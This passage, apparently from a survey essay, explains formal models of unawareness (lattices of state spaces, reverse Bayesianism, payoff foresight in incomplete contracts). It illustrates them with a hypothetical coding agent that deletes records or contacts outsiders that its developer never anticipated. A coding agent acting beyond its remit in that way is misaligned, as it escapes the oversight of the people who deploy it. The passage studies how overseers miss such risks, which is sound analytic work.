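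In the example, these conditions settle what the developer considers possible in the other five states. At (*d*) and (¬*d*), the set of states the developer considers possible must again be {(*d*), (¬*d*)}, because projections preserve knowledge. At (*o*), confinedness allows the developer to reason only in *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub> or *S*<sub>∅</sub>. If the developer reasoned in *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub>, they would be aware of outside contact at (*o*) but unaware of it at (*d*, *o*), a fuller description of the same situation. This cannot happen because projections preserve ignorance, so the developer considers only the blank state possible. The same holds at (¬*o*) and at the blank state itself.

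Knowledge has the same definition as before, with Π in place of *P*. If no state meets it, *K*(*E*) is the empty event of *E*'s base space. Unawareness follows Modica and Rustichini's definition, not knowing and not knowing that one does not know:

*U*(*E*) = ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*)

The calculation for deletion runs as follows.

1. The set {(*d*), (¬*d*)} does not lie within [*d*], so *K*[*d*] is empty.
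2. Its negation, ¬*K*[*d*], is therefore *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>↑. In all six states that mention deletion, the developer does not know that the agent deletes records.
3. The set {(*d*), (¬*d*)} does lie within *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>↑, so *K*¬*K*[*d*] is also *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>↑. The developer knows about this ignorance.
4. *U*[*d*] is empty, so the developer is aware of deletion.

For outside contact, the third step has a different result.

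1. No set that the developer considers possible lies within [*o*], so *K*[*o*] is empty.
2. ¬*K*[*o*] is *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub>↑.
3. Neither (*d*) nor (¬*d*) mentions outside contact, so neither belongs to *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub>↑, and nor does the blank state. *K*¬*K*[*o*] is therefore empty.
4. Both halves of the definition hold throughout *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub>↑, so *U*[*o*] = *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub>↑. This includes all four states of *S*<sub>{*d*,*o*}</sub>.

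In the ordinary model of the previous section, *K*¬*K*(*O*) was the whole set of states. Here it is empty.

If the true state is (¬*d*, *o*), in which the agent leaves the records alone and files a support request, the developer has both an information gap about deletion and a conception gap about outside contact. Better information would close only the information gap. If trial runs showed for certain that the agent does not delete records, Π(¬*d*, *o*) would shrink to {(¬*d*)}, but the developer would still be reasoning in *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>.

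### What the model implies for a drafter

Heifetz and colleagues prove that awareness is symmetric, as Modica and Rustichini required: anyone aware of an event is also aware of its negation. A developer who can write a clause requiring the agent to contact outsiders can therefore also write one forbidding it. A developer with a conception gap here can write neither, because they have not conceived of the question of whether the agent should contact outsiders.

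Under *weak negative introspection*, someone who does not know an event, but is aware of not knowing it, knows that they do not know it. The developer can therefore list every open factual question within their vocabulary and design a trial run for each. That list could cover all the developer's information gaps and still omit outside contact.

The model satisfies KU and AU introspection, so a developer who has overlooked outside contact is also unaware of having overlooked it. Rereading the draft would not reveal the omission, and neither would a review form with the question "Which possibilities have you left out?" The basic model also cannot represent the vaguer thought that something is missing, though later models can.

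*Weak necessitation* means that being aware of an event is the same as knowing the trivial truths in its vocabulary. To be aware of outside contact, the developer has to know that the agent either contacts an outsider or does not. A developer who is unaware of outside contact doesn't know this one trivial truth but can still know everything about deletion, which is how the model avoids the impossibility theorem. The restriction on events is essential to this. Heifetz and colleagues point out that the theorem would apply again if all the states were put into one ordinary space with the same Π.

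Weak necessitation also implies that anyone aware of the basic statements in a vocabulary is aware of every combination of them. If the developer has thought of deletion and of outside contact, the model treats them as also aware that the agent could delete a customer's record and then tell the payment company that the customer never existed. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, concedes that this assumption is not harmless, since people sometimes fail to connect thoughts they already have. It may be a serious limitation for oversight, because many surprising behaviors of AI systems are combinations of familiar steps. An analyst could enter the combination as a separate basic statement, but the model would then lose the logical link between the combination and its parts.

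Generalized reflexivity has a cost too. It rules out false certainty, so the model has no place for the mistaken developer in Holliday's objection.

The word "vocabulary" may suggest that the developer lacks a term, but Heifetz and colleagues also mention readings in which people differ in what they perceive or run out of time to find a better description. The structure is the same in each case, so it does not distinguish inattention from a missing concept.

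### An auditor who wonders what the developer has in mind

For a developer alone, *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub> and *S*<sub>∅</sub> hardly matter. They become necessary when people think about one another's awareness.

Suppose an auditor has both issues in mind and has read the complete records of the test. The auditor knows that the agent deleted nothing and contacted the payment company, but does not know which issues the developer had considered. The richest states must also specify whether the developer had considered both issues, only deletion, only outside contact, or neither. With four combinations of facts and four possibilities for what the developer had considered, *S*<sub>{*d*,*o*}</sub> has sixteen states.

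The auditor considers four of these states possible. They agree on the facts but differ in the developer's frame of mind. The set of states that the developer considers possible lies in *S*<sub>{*d*,*o*}</sub> in the first, *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub> in the second, *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub> in the third and *S*<sub>∅</sub> in the fourth. If the model lacked one of these spaces, the auditor could not consider the corresponding hypothesis about the developer.

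The poorer spaces also need extra states. A developer who is aware only of deletion may wonder whether a colleague has thought of it. This reasoning takes place in *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>, so that space needs states in which the colleague reasons in *S*<sub>∅</sub>. Heifetz and colleagues note that Modica and Rustichini's one-person model has no such states, because one person's reasoning never reaches them. They also criticize an early many-person model by the economist Jing Li, in which anyone who is certain of the answers to all the questions they are aware of must also know which issues everybody else is aware of. That model could not describe the auditor, who knows all the facts but is unsure what the developer is aware of.

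*Awareness Logic* (Belardinelli and Rendsvig, 2021) describes a similar case about the sale of a firm. The owner has thought of an innovation and a lawsuit that would affect the firm's value, but does not know whether the buyer has thought of the lawsuit. The owner also considers it possible that the buyer believes the owner has thought of neither.

### Trade between people who overlook different things

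Their case extends the best-known application of unawareness structures. In Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's original version, a firm is worth 100 Taler. An innovation would add 10 and a lawsuit would subtract 10. The buyer has thought only of the innovation, and the owner only of the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen.

The buyer offers 100. She thinks the firm is worth either 100 or 110, so she strictly prefers to buy. The owner thinks it is worth either 90 or 100, so he strictly prefers to sell. Each believes the other has no reason to value the firm at anything but 100 and would therefore be indifferent to trading at that price, which explains the other's willingness. Both are willing to trade at 100 in every state of every space, so their willingness is *common knowledge*, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

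Standard theory rules this out. Suppose it is common knowledge in an ordinary model that both are willing to trade at 100, and suppose that whatever people know is true. Then there is a set of states in which both are willing to trade and nobody considers any state outside the set possible. In each of these states, the buyer considers the true state possible, and she is willing to buy only if the firm is worth at least 100 in every state she considers possible. So the firm is worth at least 100 throughout the set. The same reasoning applied to the owner shows that it is worth at most 100, so it is worth exactly 100 throughout the set and neither of them can expect a gain.

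The example depends on the price. At 101, the owner could no longer explain the offer, because he thinks the buyer values the firm at exactly 100, and he might start to wonder what she knows. The example therefore shows that differences in awareness can produce trade that standard theory rules out, but not that they usually do.

It also shows that unawareness can distort a person's estimate of possible losses. If the lawsuit happens and the innovation does not, the firm is worth 90, although the buyer was certain it was worth at least 100. Heifetz and colleagues describe the people in their model as free from delusion, but this applies to events, not to the values people attach to them. A developer and a supplier could likewise sign a purchase agreement because each expects to gain from something the other has overlooked. Their signatures would then be poor evidence that the terms cover what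 matters.

### Awareness lists and sets of questions

Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic describes the same sale with four states instead of nine. In Schipper's version, neither the buyer nor the owner can tell any of the four states apart. At each state, the buyer has a list of sentences about the innovation, and the owner has a list of sentences about the lawsuit.

The lists can represent distinctions that a lattice cannot. A list may contain "*A* and *B*" without "*B* and *A*", although both sentences describe the same event. Schipper suggests applying this to search results, where people stop reading once they find something satisfactory and never learn what came further down. A developer who reads only the first page of a long catalog of AI risks similarly doesn't learn about the risks on later pages.

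However, such a model describes people only from an outside observer's view, because a buyer who saw it would learn about the lawsuit. In the lattice, the spaces that include at most the innovation form a smaller model that the buyer could have drawn herself. Similarly, the developer could draw *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub> and *S*<sub>∅</sub> and would have no reason to think the drawing was incomplete.

The choice between the two kinds of model hardly matters for many purposes. Belardinelli and Rendsvig report a result by Halpern and Rêgo that the two agree on every statement about explicit knowledge and awareness if awareness of a sentence depends only on awareness of its basic statements and each person's information sorts the states into separate groups.

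Belardinelli and Rendsvig object that Π combines uncertainty and unawareness in one map, so the lattice does not show what information a person has about an issue they have not considered. This omission matters for oversight. One developer may have a network log that records the support request and never look for it, while another may have no log at all. In both cases, Π(¬*d*, *o*) can be {(*d*), (¬*d*)}, although the first developer could close the gap in a minute.

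*Information Structures with Unawareness* (Li 2008) separates the two kinds of information. Its model starts with a list of yes-or-no questions. At each state, an *awareness function* gives the questions the person has in mind, and a possibility correspondence over the full set of states gives the facts contained in the person's information. The person's own view is the projection of those facts onto the questions they have in mind.

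Suppose the first developer's log shows whether the agent contacted an outsider but not whether a deletion was wrongful. In (¬*d*, *o*), the factual information is {(*d*, *o*), (¬*d*, *o*)}. The developer has only deletion in mind, so the projection is {(*d*), (¬*d*)}, and the log seems uninformative. When a colleague asks whether the agent could have contacted anyone, the developer starts to consider both questions. The developer's view becomes {(*d*, *o*), (¬*d*, *o*)}, and the developer now knows about the contact, even though the colleague's question supplied no facts about the test. Li uses this to describe Watson, who would see at once that there was no intruder if somebody asked him. An auditor therefore cannot find out which risks developers already have in mind by asking about particular ones, because asking brings those risks to mind.

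Schipper argues against interpreting unused information as what a person would know if they became aware of the issue, because becoming aware may also change their information. This objection is weaker for a network log, whose contents stay the same when somebody thinks to read it.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* tries to repair another difficulty with Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge. Suppose the developer's records imply that the agent contacted an outsider, and that it does so only after deleting something. Together these imply that the agent deleted something. Because the developer has the concept of deletion, the definition counts them as explicitly knowing about it, even though they could infer it only through the concept of contacting an outsider, which they lack. Projecting the facts onto the developer's questions, as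 Li does, gives the same result.

### Logic, games and probabilities

In a 2008 paper, Heifetz and colleagues show that a lattice of spaces arises from ordinary logical ingredients, so it is more than a clever device for getting around a theorem. They start with a language that has basic statements, "not", "and", and "this person knows that". They assume, among other axioms, that whatever a person knows is true and that people know what they know. A person is aware of a complex sentence exactly when they are aware of each basic statement in it.

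They then build states out of sentences. For each set of basic statements, they take the sentences built only from that set. A state is a consistent collection of these sentences to which no more can be added without contradiction, so for each sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation. Projecting a state to a poorer space means deleting the sentences that the poorer language lacks. Heifetz and colleagues prove that these states form an unawareness structure, which they call the *canonical model*. They also prove that a sentence follows from the axioms exactly when it is true in every state where it is defined, across all unawareness structures. The lattice therefore adds no assumptions about knowledge and awareness beyond the axioms. The axioms remain open to dispute, especially the one that makes people aware of every combination of their ideas.

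An unawareness structure describes a single moment, but a test takes time, and the developer may learn of new possibilities during it. Game theorists usually draw a sequence of moves as a tree. To allow for unawareness, several authors replace the tree with a collection of trees, the poorer of which lack some moves. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) uses the version by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. At each point in the game, the positions a player considers possible may lie in a poorer tree than the one the player is actually moving in. The player may later see something new and start to reason in a richer tree. Until then, the player plans as if their present view of the game will last.

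Surprises create a problem for these models. Suppose the payment company answers the agent's support request. A developer who still has not thought of the agent contacting outsiders might conclude that a colleague wrote to the company. Foo and Schipper note that players who cannot explain how they reached a position may "make up" past events in this way. They add a condition that rules this out, because their theorem about strategies fails without the condition. Anyone applying their results to AI oversight would have to check that this condition holds, since inventing a familiar explanation for a strange event seems a natural mistake for a developer.

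Experience does not always remove unawareness. In *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc*, Schipper and Zhang (2025) study couples who discover things about each other and change partners when their preferences change. The process can settle into an outcome where nobody has reason to leave and nobody discovers anything new, even though some people remain unaware of things that would matter to them. Similarly, if a test routine looks only for deletions, each uneventful run could leave the developer with no reason to look for anything else.

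Heifetz, Meier and Schipper added probabilities to their structures in 2013. In each state, a person has a probability distribution over the states of one space. In the earlier example, the developer assigns 0.05 to the state with deletion, (*d*), and 0.95 to the state without it, (¬*d*). The two probabilities add up to 1, and the developer has assigned no number to outside contact.

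## Whether unawareness is more than assigning zero probability

A developer who has never thought of outside contact and one who is certain it won't happen both leave it out of the requirements. A skeptic may therefore say that unawareness is just assigning probability zero and needs no lattice of state spaces. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who called this view "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature and did not know whether it was true.

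### A mention that carries no information

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, propose a simple test to distinguish unawareness from assigning zero probability, which is to tell the person that some event "might or might not happen". This statement is always true, so it conveys no information. Someone who gave the event probability zero has already considered it and has no reason to change plans, while someone who had not thought of it may change their plans. For example, if a colleague remarks that the coding agent might or might not contact an outsider, a developer who had not thought of this may add a clause to the contract, but one who had already ruled it out will not.

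In practice, mentioning a possibility usually conveys some information about how likely it is. A colleague who brings up outside contact probably has a reason, so a developer who had thought such contact unlikely might now think it more likely. The test works better when nobody chose the possibility because it seemed likely, for example when it comes from a long, standard checklist.

Dekel and colleagues also argue from the length of contracts. Short contracts are attractive partly because the near future is easier to foresee. People who merely gave unforeseen events probability zero would see no harm in leaving them out of a contract, so they would not have this reason to prefer a short one. But the argument only works for people who suspect that they are missing something. The developer has no such suspicion, so it doesn't see the harm either.

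### An investment with unknown returns

The survey also considers how people evaluate an option whose result depends on an event they have overlooked. Someone can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. The results depend on the weather and on whether there is a revolution in Haiti:

| Option | Rain and revolution | Rain only | Revolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
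| Save the money | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

Suppose the person has thought only about the weather. Their own table has a column for rain, containing 5, 0 and an unknown *x*, and a column for no rain, containing 6, 8 and an unknown *x*′. The true payoffs don't determine *x*, because "rain" covers one state in which the investment loses 100 and another in which it gains 10.

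Modica, Rustichini and Tallon propose that people tacitly assume there will be no revolution. Both unknowns are then 10, and investing looks best in any weather. Someone who gave the revolution probability zero would make the same choice, so in this case the skeptic is right about behavior. Dekel and colleagues note that the choices can differ in other settings, for example when bankruptcy carries a large penalty.

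Ghirardato instead lets the person see a set of possible results, here −100 and 10, and weigh the worst against the best. If the worst has weight α, investing is worth −100α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 110α. With an even chance of rain, the umbrella is worth 5.5, so the person prefers it once α exceeds about 0.04. This person behaves quite differently from someone who is certain there will be no revolution, but they already have a loss of 100 in mind, so they are not much like the developer. Dekel and colleagues raise a different objection, that Ghirardato assumes this view of the investment without showing how to infer it from the person's choices.

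In 1998, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini conceded that research on unforeseen events had no decisive example comparable to Daniel Ellsberg's. In 1961, Ellsberg had described plausible choices that no assignment of probabilities could explain.

### Three contracts and a lawsuit

Schipper later found a pattern of choices that fits unawareness but not probability zero. He combines the lattice with standard expected utility theory, giving a person a separate ranking of options and set of probabilities for each state space they might reason in. If two options have the same results in every state of that space, the person is indifferent between them, even if they differ elsewhere. The person assigns no probability, not even zero, to events that cannot be expressed in the space.

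An event is *null* for someone if changing what an option yields when the event happens never affects their choices. Schipper proves that a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null. If the person instead gives the event probability zero, only the event is null, because they are certain of its negation and so care what they get if the negation is true.

His example concerns the buyer of a firm that may face a lawsuit. Three contracts differ only in one clause:

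- Under contract 1, the buyer is responsible for the lawsuit.
- Under contract 2, the seller is responsible.
- Under contract 3, the seller is responsible, and the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but prefers contract 2 to contract 3 because they expect to make the extra payment. A buyer who is certain of the lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3, but not between contracts 1 and 2. Only an unaware buyer is indifferent among all three, because the probabilities of a lawsuit and of no lawsuit must add up to 1, so they cannot both be zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, draws the contrast using bets, noting that someone who gives an event probability zero would willingly bet their entire wealth against it.

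The test is hard to run because the buyer has to choose among the contracts without noticing the clause about the lawsuit, which is possible in a long legal document but not in a short one. If a supplier offered the developer an agreement with a bonus for every test without outside contact, reading the bonus clause would make the developer aware that such contact could happen. Schipper also discusses a version of his model in which people read the fine print of every option, and in that version their choices reveal very little about what they were unaware of.

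### Probabilities that nobody holds

The skeptic can still try to treat unawareness as zero probability by putting the nine states from the coding example's four spaces into one ordinary set. In this set, (*d*) has the developer's probability of 0.05, (¬*d*) has the remaining 0.95, and each of the other seven states has zero. Schipper calls this kind of model *impersonal expected utility* and proves that it predicts the same choices as the lattice version.

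In this model, the event that the agent contacts an outsider and the event that it doesn't both have probability zero. Their probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because together the two events contain only the six states that mention outside contact. But nothing in the single set of states marks the second event as the negation of the first. The ordinary complement of "the agent contacts an outsider" also contains (*d*) and (¬*d*), and has probability 1. An analyst needs the lattice to identify the negation, which makes the impersonal model unnecessary. The impersonal model also uses zero for both "ruled out" and "never considered", even though the three contracts show that these can lead to different choices.

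Schipper also objects that the probabilities don't belong to the person. Economists often model people as if they calculated with probabilities. Most people don't, but in principle they could. The developer could not use the impersonal probabilities, because anyone who reasons "I give outside contact probability zero because I am unaware of it" is thinking about outside contact.

This objection will not trouble someone who only wants to predict which clauses the developer writes today. The skeptic can predict behavior with a zero probability, but only by giving up the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. The difference between the two kinds of zero matters more once the developer starts to think about outside contact.

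### When a possibility comes to mind

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, gives the new probability of *B* after learning *A* as

*P*(*B* | *A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) / *P*(*A*)

If *B* had probability zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero whatever *A* is, so no evidence can raise *B*'s probability. If *A* had probability zero, the rule divides by zero. If *B* is missing from the state space, it has no probability to update, and Bayes' rule can't add it because the rule can only rule out states, not add them.

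Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for the opposite process. They define a state as an assignment of one consequence to each act, using the acts a person could take and the consequences the person can think of. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight. Columbus presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but he could not have listed the discovery of a new continent among the consequences of sailing west.

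Karni and Vierø treat some discoveries differently. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. They model this as the discovery of a link, previously given probability zero, between a known act and a known consequence. This seems to assume the doctors had considered the link, which they probably never did. The assumption arises because their construction counts every combination of known acts and consequences as conceivable.

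The relative likelihoods of the old states stay the same whether the new state was missing or had probability zero. Suppose the developer expects a test to be harmless with probability 0.90 and to involve a wrongful deletion with probability 0.10. A colleague then mentions that the test could involve outside contact, and the developer gives this new outcome probability 0.05. The old outcomes share the remaining 0.95 in the same 9-to-1 ratio as before.

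| Outcome | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Deletes records | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Contacts an outsider | None | Chosen by the developer | 0.05 |

A harmless test is still nine times as likely as a deletion. Karni and Vierø derive this from an assumption about choices. Imagine one option that yields 10 units of value if the test is harmless and another that yields 90 if the agent deletes records. At first both have an expected value of 9, so the developer is indifferent. If both options yield nothing in the new outcome, Karni and Vierø assume that the developer should still be indifferent, since the new outcome gives no reason to prefer either. The ratio of the two probabilities must therefore stay at 9 to 1, and both options now have an expected value of 8.55. Karni and Vierø also assume that becoming aware of something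 doesn't change how people rank gambles with known odds over the old consequences.

The rule does not determine the 0.05. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine people's starting probabilities either. This is a fair defense of their theory, but the developer who has just heard about outside contact mainly needs to know how much effort to spend on preventing it, and the rule doesn't help with that.

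### When a new idea is also evidence

Keeping the old ratios is less reasonable if the new possibility bears on the old ones. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Then somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. The affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although the person was aware of both possibilities from the start.

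Defenders of the rule could say that "they are having an affair" becomes a different proposition once the person thinks of the party, so no ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because the person would say they are still asking the same question. Defenders could also split the change into two steps, in which the person first adds the party as a possibility, keeping all ratios intact, and then learns something that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the second step.

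The same doubt applies to the developer's ratio of 9 to 1. An agent that treats an internet connection as permission to write to strangers may also treat database access as permission to delete. A developer who thinks of outside contact could therefore reasonably consider deletion more likely, relative to a harmless test, than before.

One repair is to keep the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities only when the new possibility doesn't favor either of them. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) uses two cases with the same structure to argue that this fails too.

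In one case, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. You might then reasonably assign 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant. The landlord and Bob are still equally likely, but the probability that the singer is a tenant is now 0.6, which is higher than the landlord's.

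In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then realize that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and only the lion should lose probability. But the repaired rule keeps heads and the lion equally probable, so giving Stonehenge any probability makes the fair coin seem more likely to land tails.

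The developer's example contains this ambiguity. Before the colleague spoke, "the test is harmless" and "the agent deletes nothing" described the same outcome, with probability 0.90. A support request without a deletion fits the second description but not the first. If the developer keeps the ratio of harmless tests to deletions, the probability of deletion falls to 0.095. If the developer keeps the ratio of tests without deletions to tests with them, the probability of deletion stays at 0.10, and the new 0.05 reduces the probability of "harmless" to 0.85. Both ratios can stay the same only if outside contact has probability zero.

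Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that such cases conflate two stages. People first revise their picture of the possibilities and then extend their probabilities to it, so a theory of the first stage has to come before any rule for the second. The developer would therefore have to decide what the old "harmless" corresponds to in the new picture before extending any probabilities to it.

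Mahtani goes further, arguing that people can have attitudes toward possibilities they have never consciously considered. Learning of another tenant would hardly surprise a first-time visitor to communal accommodation, but would astonish an old friend who had often stayed in the flat. She attributes the difference to such attitudes. On one version of her view, both people already had a probability for another tenant, which would mean that many supposed cases of unawareness are not really unawareness. She leaves aside radically new concepts.

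This skeptical view differs from the one about zero because the hidden probability may be well above zero. The view is plausible for a developer who would say "about 5 percent" as soon as anyone asked. But that estimate played no part in drafting the requirements, and the clause is still missing.

### Experiments on unforeseen events

*Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper by Becker and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments that tested whether people keep the old ratios after something unforeseen happens. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one.

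The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), limits the finding to changes that leave parts of the old world in place. When a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a quite different one. Finding no systematic departure from the rule also doesn't show that each person follows it, because individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

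Other experiments have tested the assumption that new awareness leaves people's attitudes to risk unchanged. Schipper reports that he and Ma could not reject this assumption in 2017, but their participants became aware only of additional outcomes in some lotteries. He expects the assumption to hold better for such modest discoveries than for ones that transform a person's outlook.

He also shows that slight doubt about the old probabilities can break the pattern. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in a view on which *p* and not-*p* are equally likely, and 10 percent confident in a view on which *p* is twice as likely as not-*p*, and they act on the view they trust most. When a new possibility comes to mind, the first view could develop in ten ways, each with 9 percent of their confidence, while the second develops in only one way and keeps its 10 percent. The second view is now the most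 trusted, so the ratio jumps from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. This result depends on acting on a single view. If they averaged the views instead, their ratio would not change.

### When more information makes things worse

In standard decision theory, free information cannot be expected to hurt a person deciding alone, because they can always ignore it. This is no longer true if the person is unaware of something relevant.

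An invented extension of the coding example shows how. The approval step takes two hours per test, which was worthwhile when the expected loss from deletion was ten hours. Suppose the approver reads all of the agent's planned actions, and so would also stop a support request. Outside contact has a true expected loss of five hours, which the developer has not considered. Trial runs now show that the expected loss from deletion is only one hour, so the developer drops the approval step and expects to save an hour. The true expected loss rises from two hours to six. If the trial runs had shown that deletion was more likely than expected, the developer would have kept the step and gained nothing. The trial runs therefore do harm on average, even though their results are accurate.

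*The value of information and the value of awareness* shows that these two values, suitably defined, add up to a constant, so the more a person stands to gain from awareness, the less they stand to gain from information.

Galanis (2016), in *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness*, studies people who trade to insure one another. Standard theory implies that public news can hurt everyone in such a market if they are risk averse and fully insured, since it can arrive before they have traded away their risks. Galanis gives examples with unawareness in which public news instead makes some people strictly better off at the expense of others. Everyone in these examples has the same information and awareness, so the losses are not caused by somebody else knowing or noticing more.

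## Standard contract theory's reply: foreseeing payoffs may be enough

Being unaware of an event may differ from assigning it zero probability and still make no difference to a contract. Outside contact matters to the developer because of the losses it would cause. If the developer could attach probabilities to the possible losses, the contract could refer to the losses and the parties could describe the events later. Maskin and Tirole proved in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that this works under certain conditions.

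Their result, the *irrelevance theorem*, relies on *payoff foresight*, the ability to assign probabilities to one's possible gains and losses without being able to describe the events behind them. Parties who have it can write a contract that leaves them no worse off than if they could describe every event in advance. They may still fall short of the ideal for other reasons, such as courts being unable to observe effort.

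Some economists explained simple contracts by saying that the parties could not foresee events. The same economists assumed that the parties could calculate what each contract would be worth to them and how much to invest under it. Maskin and Tirole object that anyone who can do this calculation already has payoff foresight.

### A contract that never describes the good

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives the simplest version. A seller will develop a good and make one unit of it for a buyer. Neither can describe the good when they sign the contract, because its characteristics depend on research the seller hasn't done yet. The seller spends *e*<sub>1</sub> on this research, which raises the good's value to the buyer, *v*. The buyer spends *e*<sub>2</sub> on developing a component that lowers the seller's production cost, *c*. Both parties later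 learn *v* and *c*. A court can verify the physical characteristics of the good and the component once they exist, but not *v*, *c* or the spending.

Maskin leaves the formulas general. For a worked example, suppose that

*v* = 8√*e*<sub>1</sub> and *c* = 18 − 4√*e*<sub>2</sub>

The seller should spend on research until one more unit of spending adds only one unit of value. This happens when 4/√*e*<sub>1</sub> = 1, so *e*<sub>1</sub> = 16 and *v* = 32. Likewise, the buyer should spend until 2/√*e*<sub>2</sub> = 1, so *e*<sub>2</sub> = 4 and *c* = 10. The project then yields a total gain of 32 − 10 − 16 − 4 = 2.

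Without a contract, the parties would bargain over the price after spending the money. If they split *v* − *c* equally, each would receive only half the benefit of their own spending. The seller would then spend at most 4 and the buyer at most 1, so *v* would be 16 and *c* would be 14. Trading would produce only 2, which would not cover the 5 they had spent, so they would do better to abandon the project.

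Maskin's contract has four stages, which the parties carry out once they know *v* and *c*:

1. The seller announces a cost, *ĉ*, and the buyer announces a value, *v̂*.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's announcement. The buyer then pays the seller a fine, *f*, and the seller offers a choice of two deals. A buyer whose value really was *v̂* must prefer the first deal. If the buyer takes the second, the challenge succeeds. If the buyer takes the first, the challenge fails and the seller pays 2*f* to a third party. In either case the parties carry out the chosen deal and the procedure ends.
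3. If the seller makes no challenge, the buyer may challenge the seller's announcement in the same way.
4. If nobody makes a challenge, the parties deliver the component and the good, and the buyer pays *v̂* + *ĉ* + *k*, where *k* is a constant they agreed on at the start.

Let *k* be −15. If both tell the truth, the price is 32 + 10 − 15 = 27. The seller gains 27 − 10 − 16 = 1 and the buyer gains 32 − 27 − 4 = 1.

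Now suppose the buyer announces a value of 26, hoping to cut the price to 21. The seller challenges, collects the fine *f*, and offers either no trade at a price of 0 or one unit at a price of 29. A buyer who valued the good at 26 would choose no trade, since taking the unit would lose them 3. This buyer values it at 32, so they take the unit and gain 3. Leaving aside the money already spent on the component, the buyer ends up with 3 − *f*, compared with 5 for telling the truth. The seller receives 29 plus the fine instead of 21.

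The seller has no reason to challenge an honest buyer, because the buyer would choose the first deal and the seller would collect *f* but pay 2*f*. The same method catches a seller who announces a cost of 14 instead of 10. The buyer can offer the seller a choice between no trade and delivery at a price of 12, and only a seller with a cost below 12 would choose delivery.

Since both parties expect to tell the truth, they also invest the right amounts. The price rises by one for each unit of value the research adds, so the seller gains *v* − *e*<sub>1</sub> − 15, which is highest when *e*<sub>1</sub> is 16. The buyer gains 15 − *c* − *e*<sub>2</sub>, which is highest when *e*<sub>2</sub> is 4. The parties therefore get the whole gain of 2 without describing the good in advance.

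Maskin does not suggest that anyone uses this contract, but he points out that auctions and options often work on similar principles.

### Facts that the parties' choices cannot reveal

In Maskin and Tirole's general version, the parties number the future actions they cannot describe and forecast each one's payoffs. The contract specifies which payoffs to bring about. After the event, one party lists the available actions and supplies a "deciphering key" that matches them to the numbers. The other party can challenge the list, for example by pointing out an available action it omits.

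Such a contract has to treat two situations alike if the parties' preferences about what is still to be decided are the same in both. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker who makes a widget, which is blue if the worker tried hard and red if not. Nobody cares about the color, but a contract that paid only for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly. If the parties cannot foresee the colors, they have to tie pay to quality, which depends partly on luck, so a risk-averse worker is worse off.

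The theorem therefore has two further conditions. If the parties have the same preferences in two situations, those situations must provide the same evidence about earlier effort, and the parties must gain nothing from insuring each other against one situation rather than the other. Maskin and Tirole found that nearly all the models they were criticizing met these conditions. Ordinary models of hidden action do not, because their contracts reward the agent for results that are evidence of effort.

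Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, explains that a contract can draw out information by offering people choices, but their choices don't depend on facts that no longer affect their future payoffs. For example, an employee's past services may no longer affect what the employee or the firm stands to gain. A contract can then depend on those services only if an enforcer can verify them.

### When the parties can change the contract

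The fine for a failed challenge has to go to a third party. If it went to the buyer, a lying buyer would refuse the unit to collect it. But the buyer and seller would both rather share the money than give it away, so they have a reason to change the contract just before the seller pays. Suppose *f* is 10 and they would split the 20 equally. The lying buyer could then get 10 by refusing the unit and only 3 by taking it, so the challenge would fail even though it was justified.

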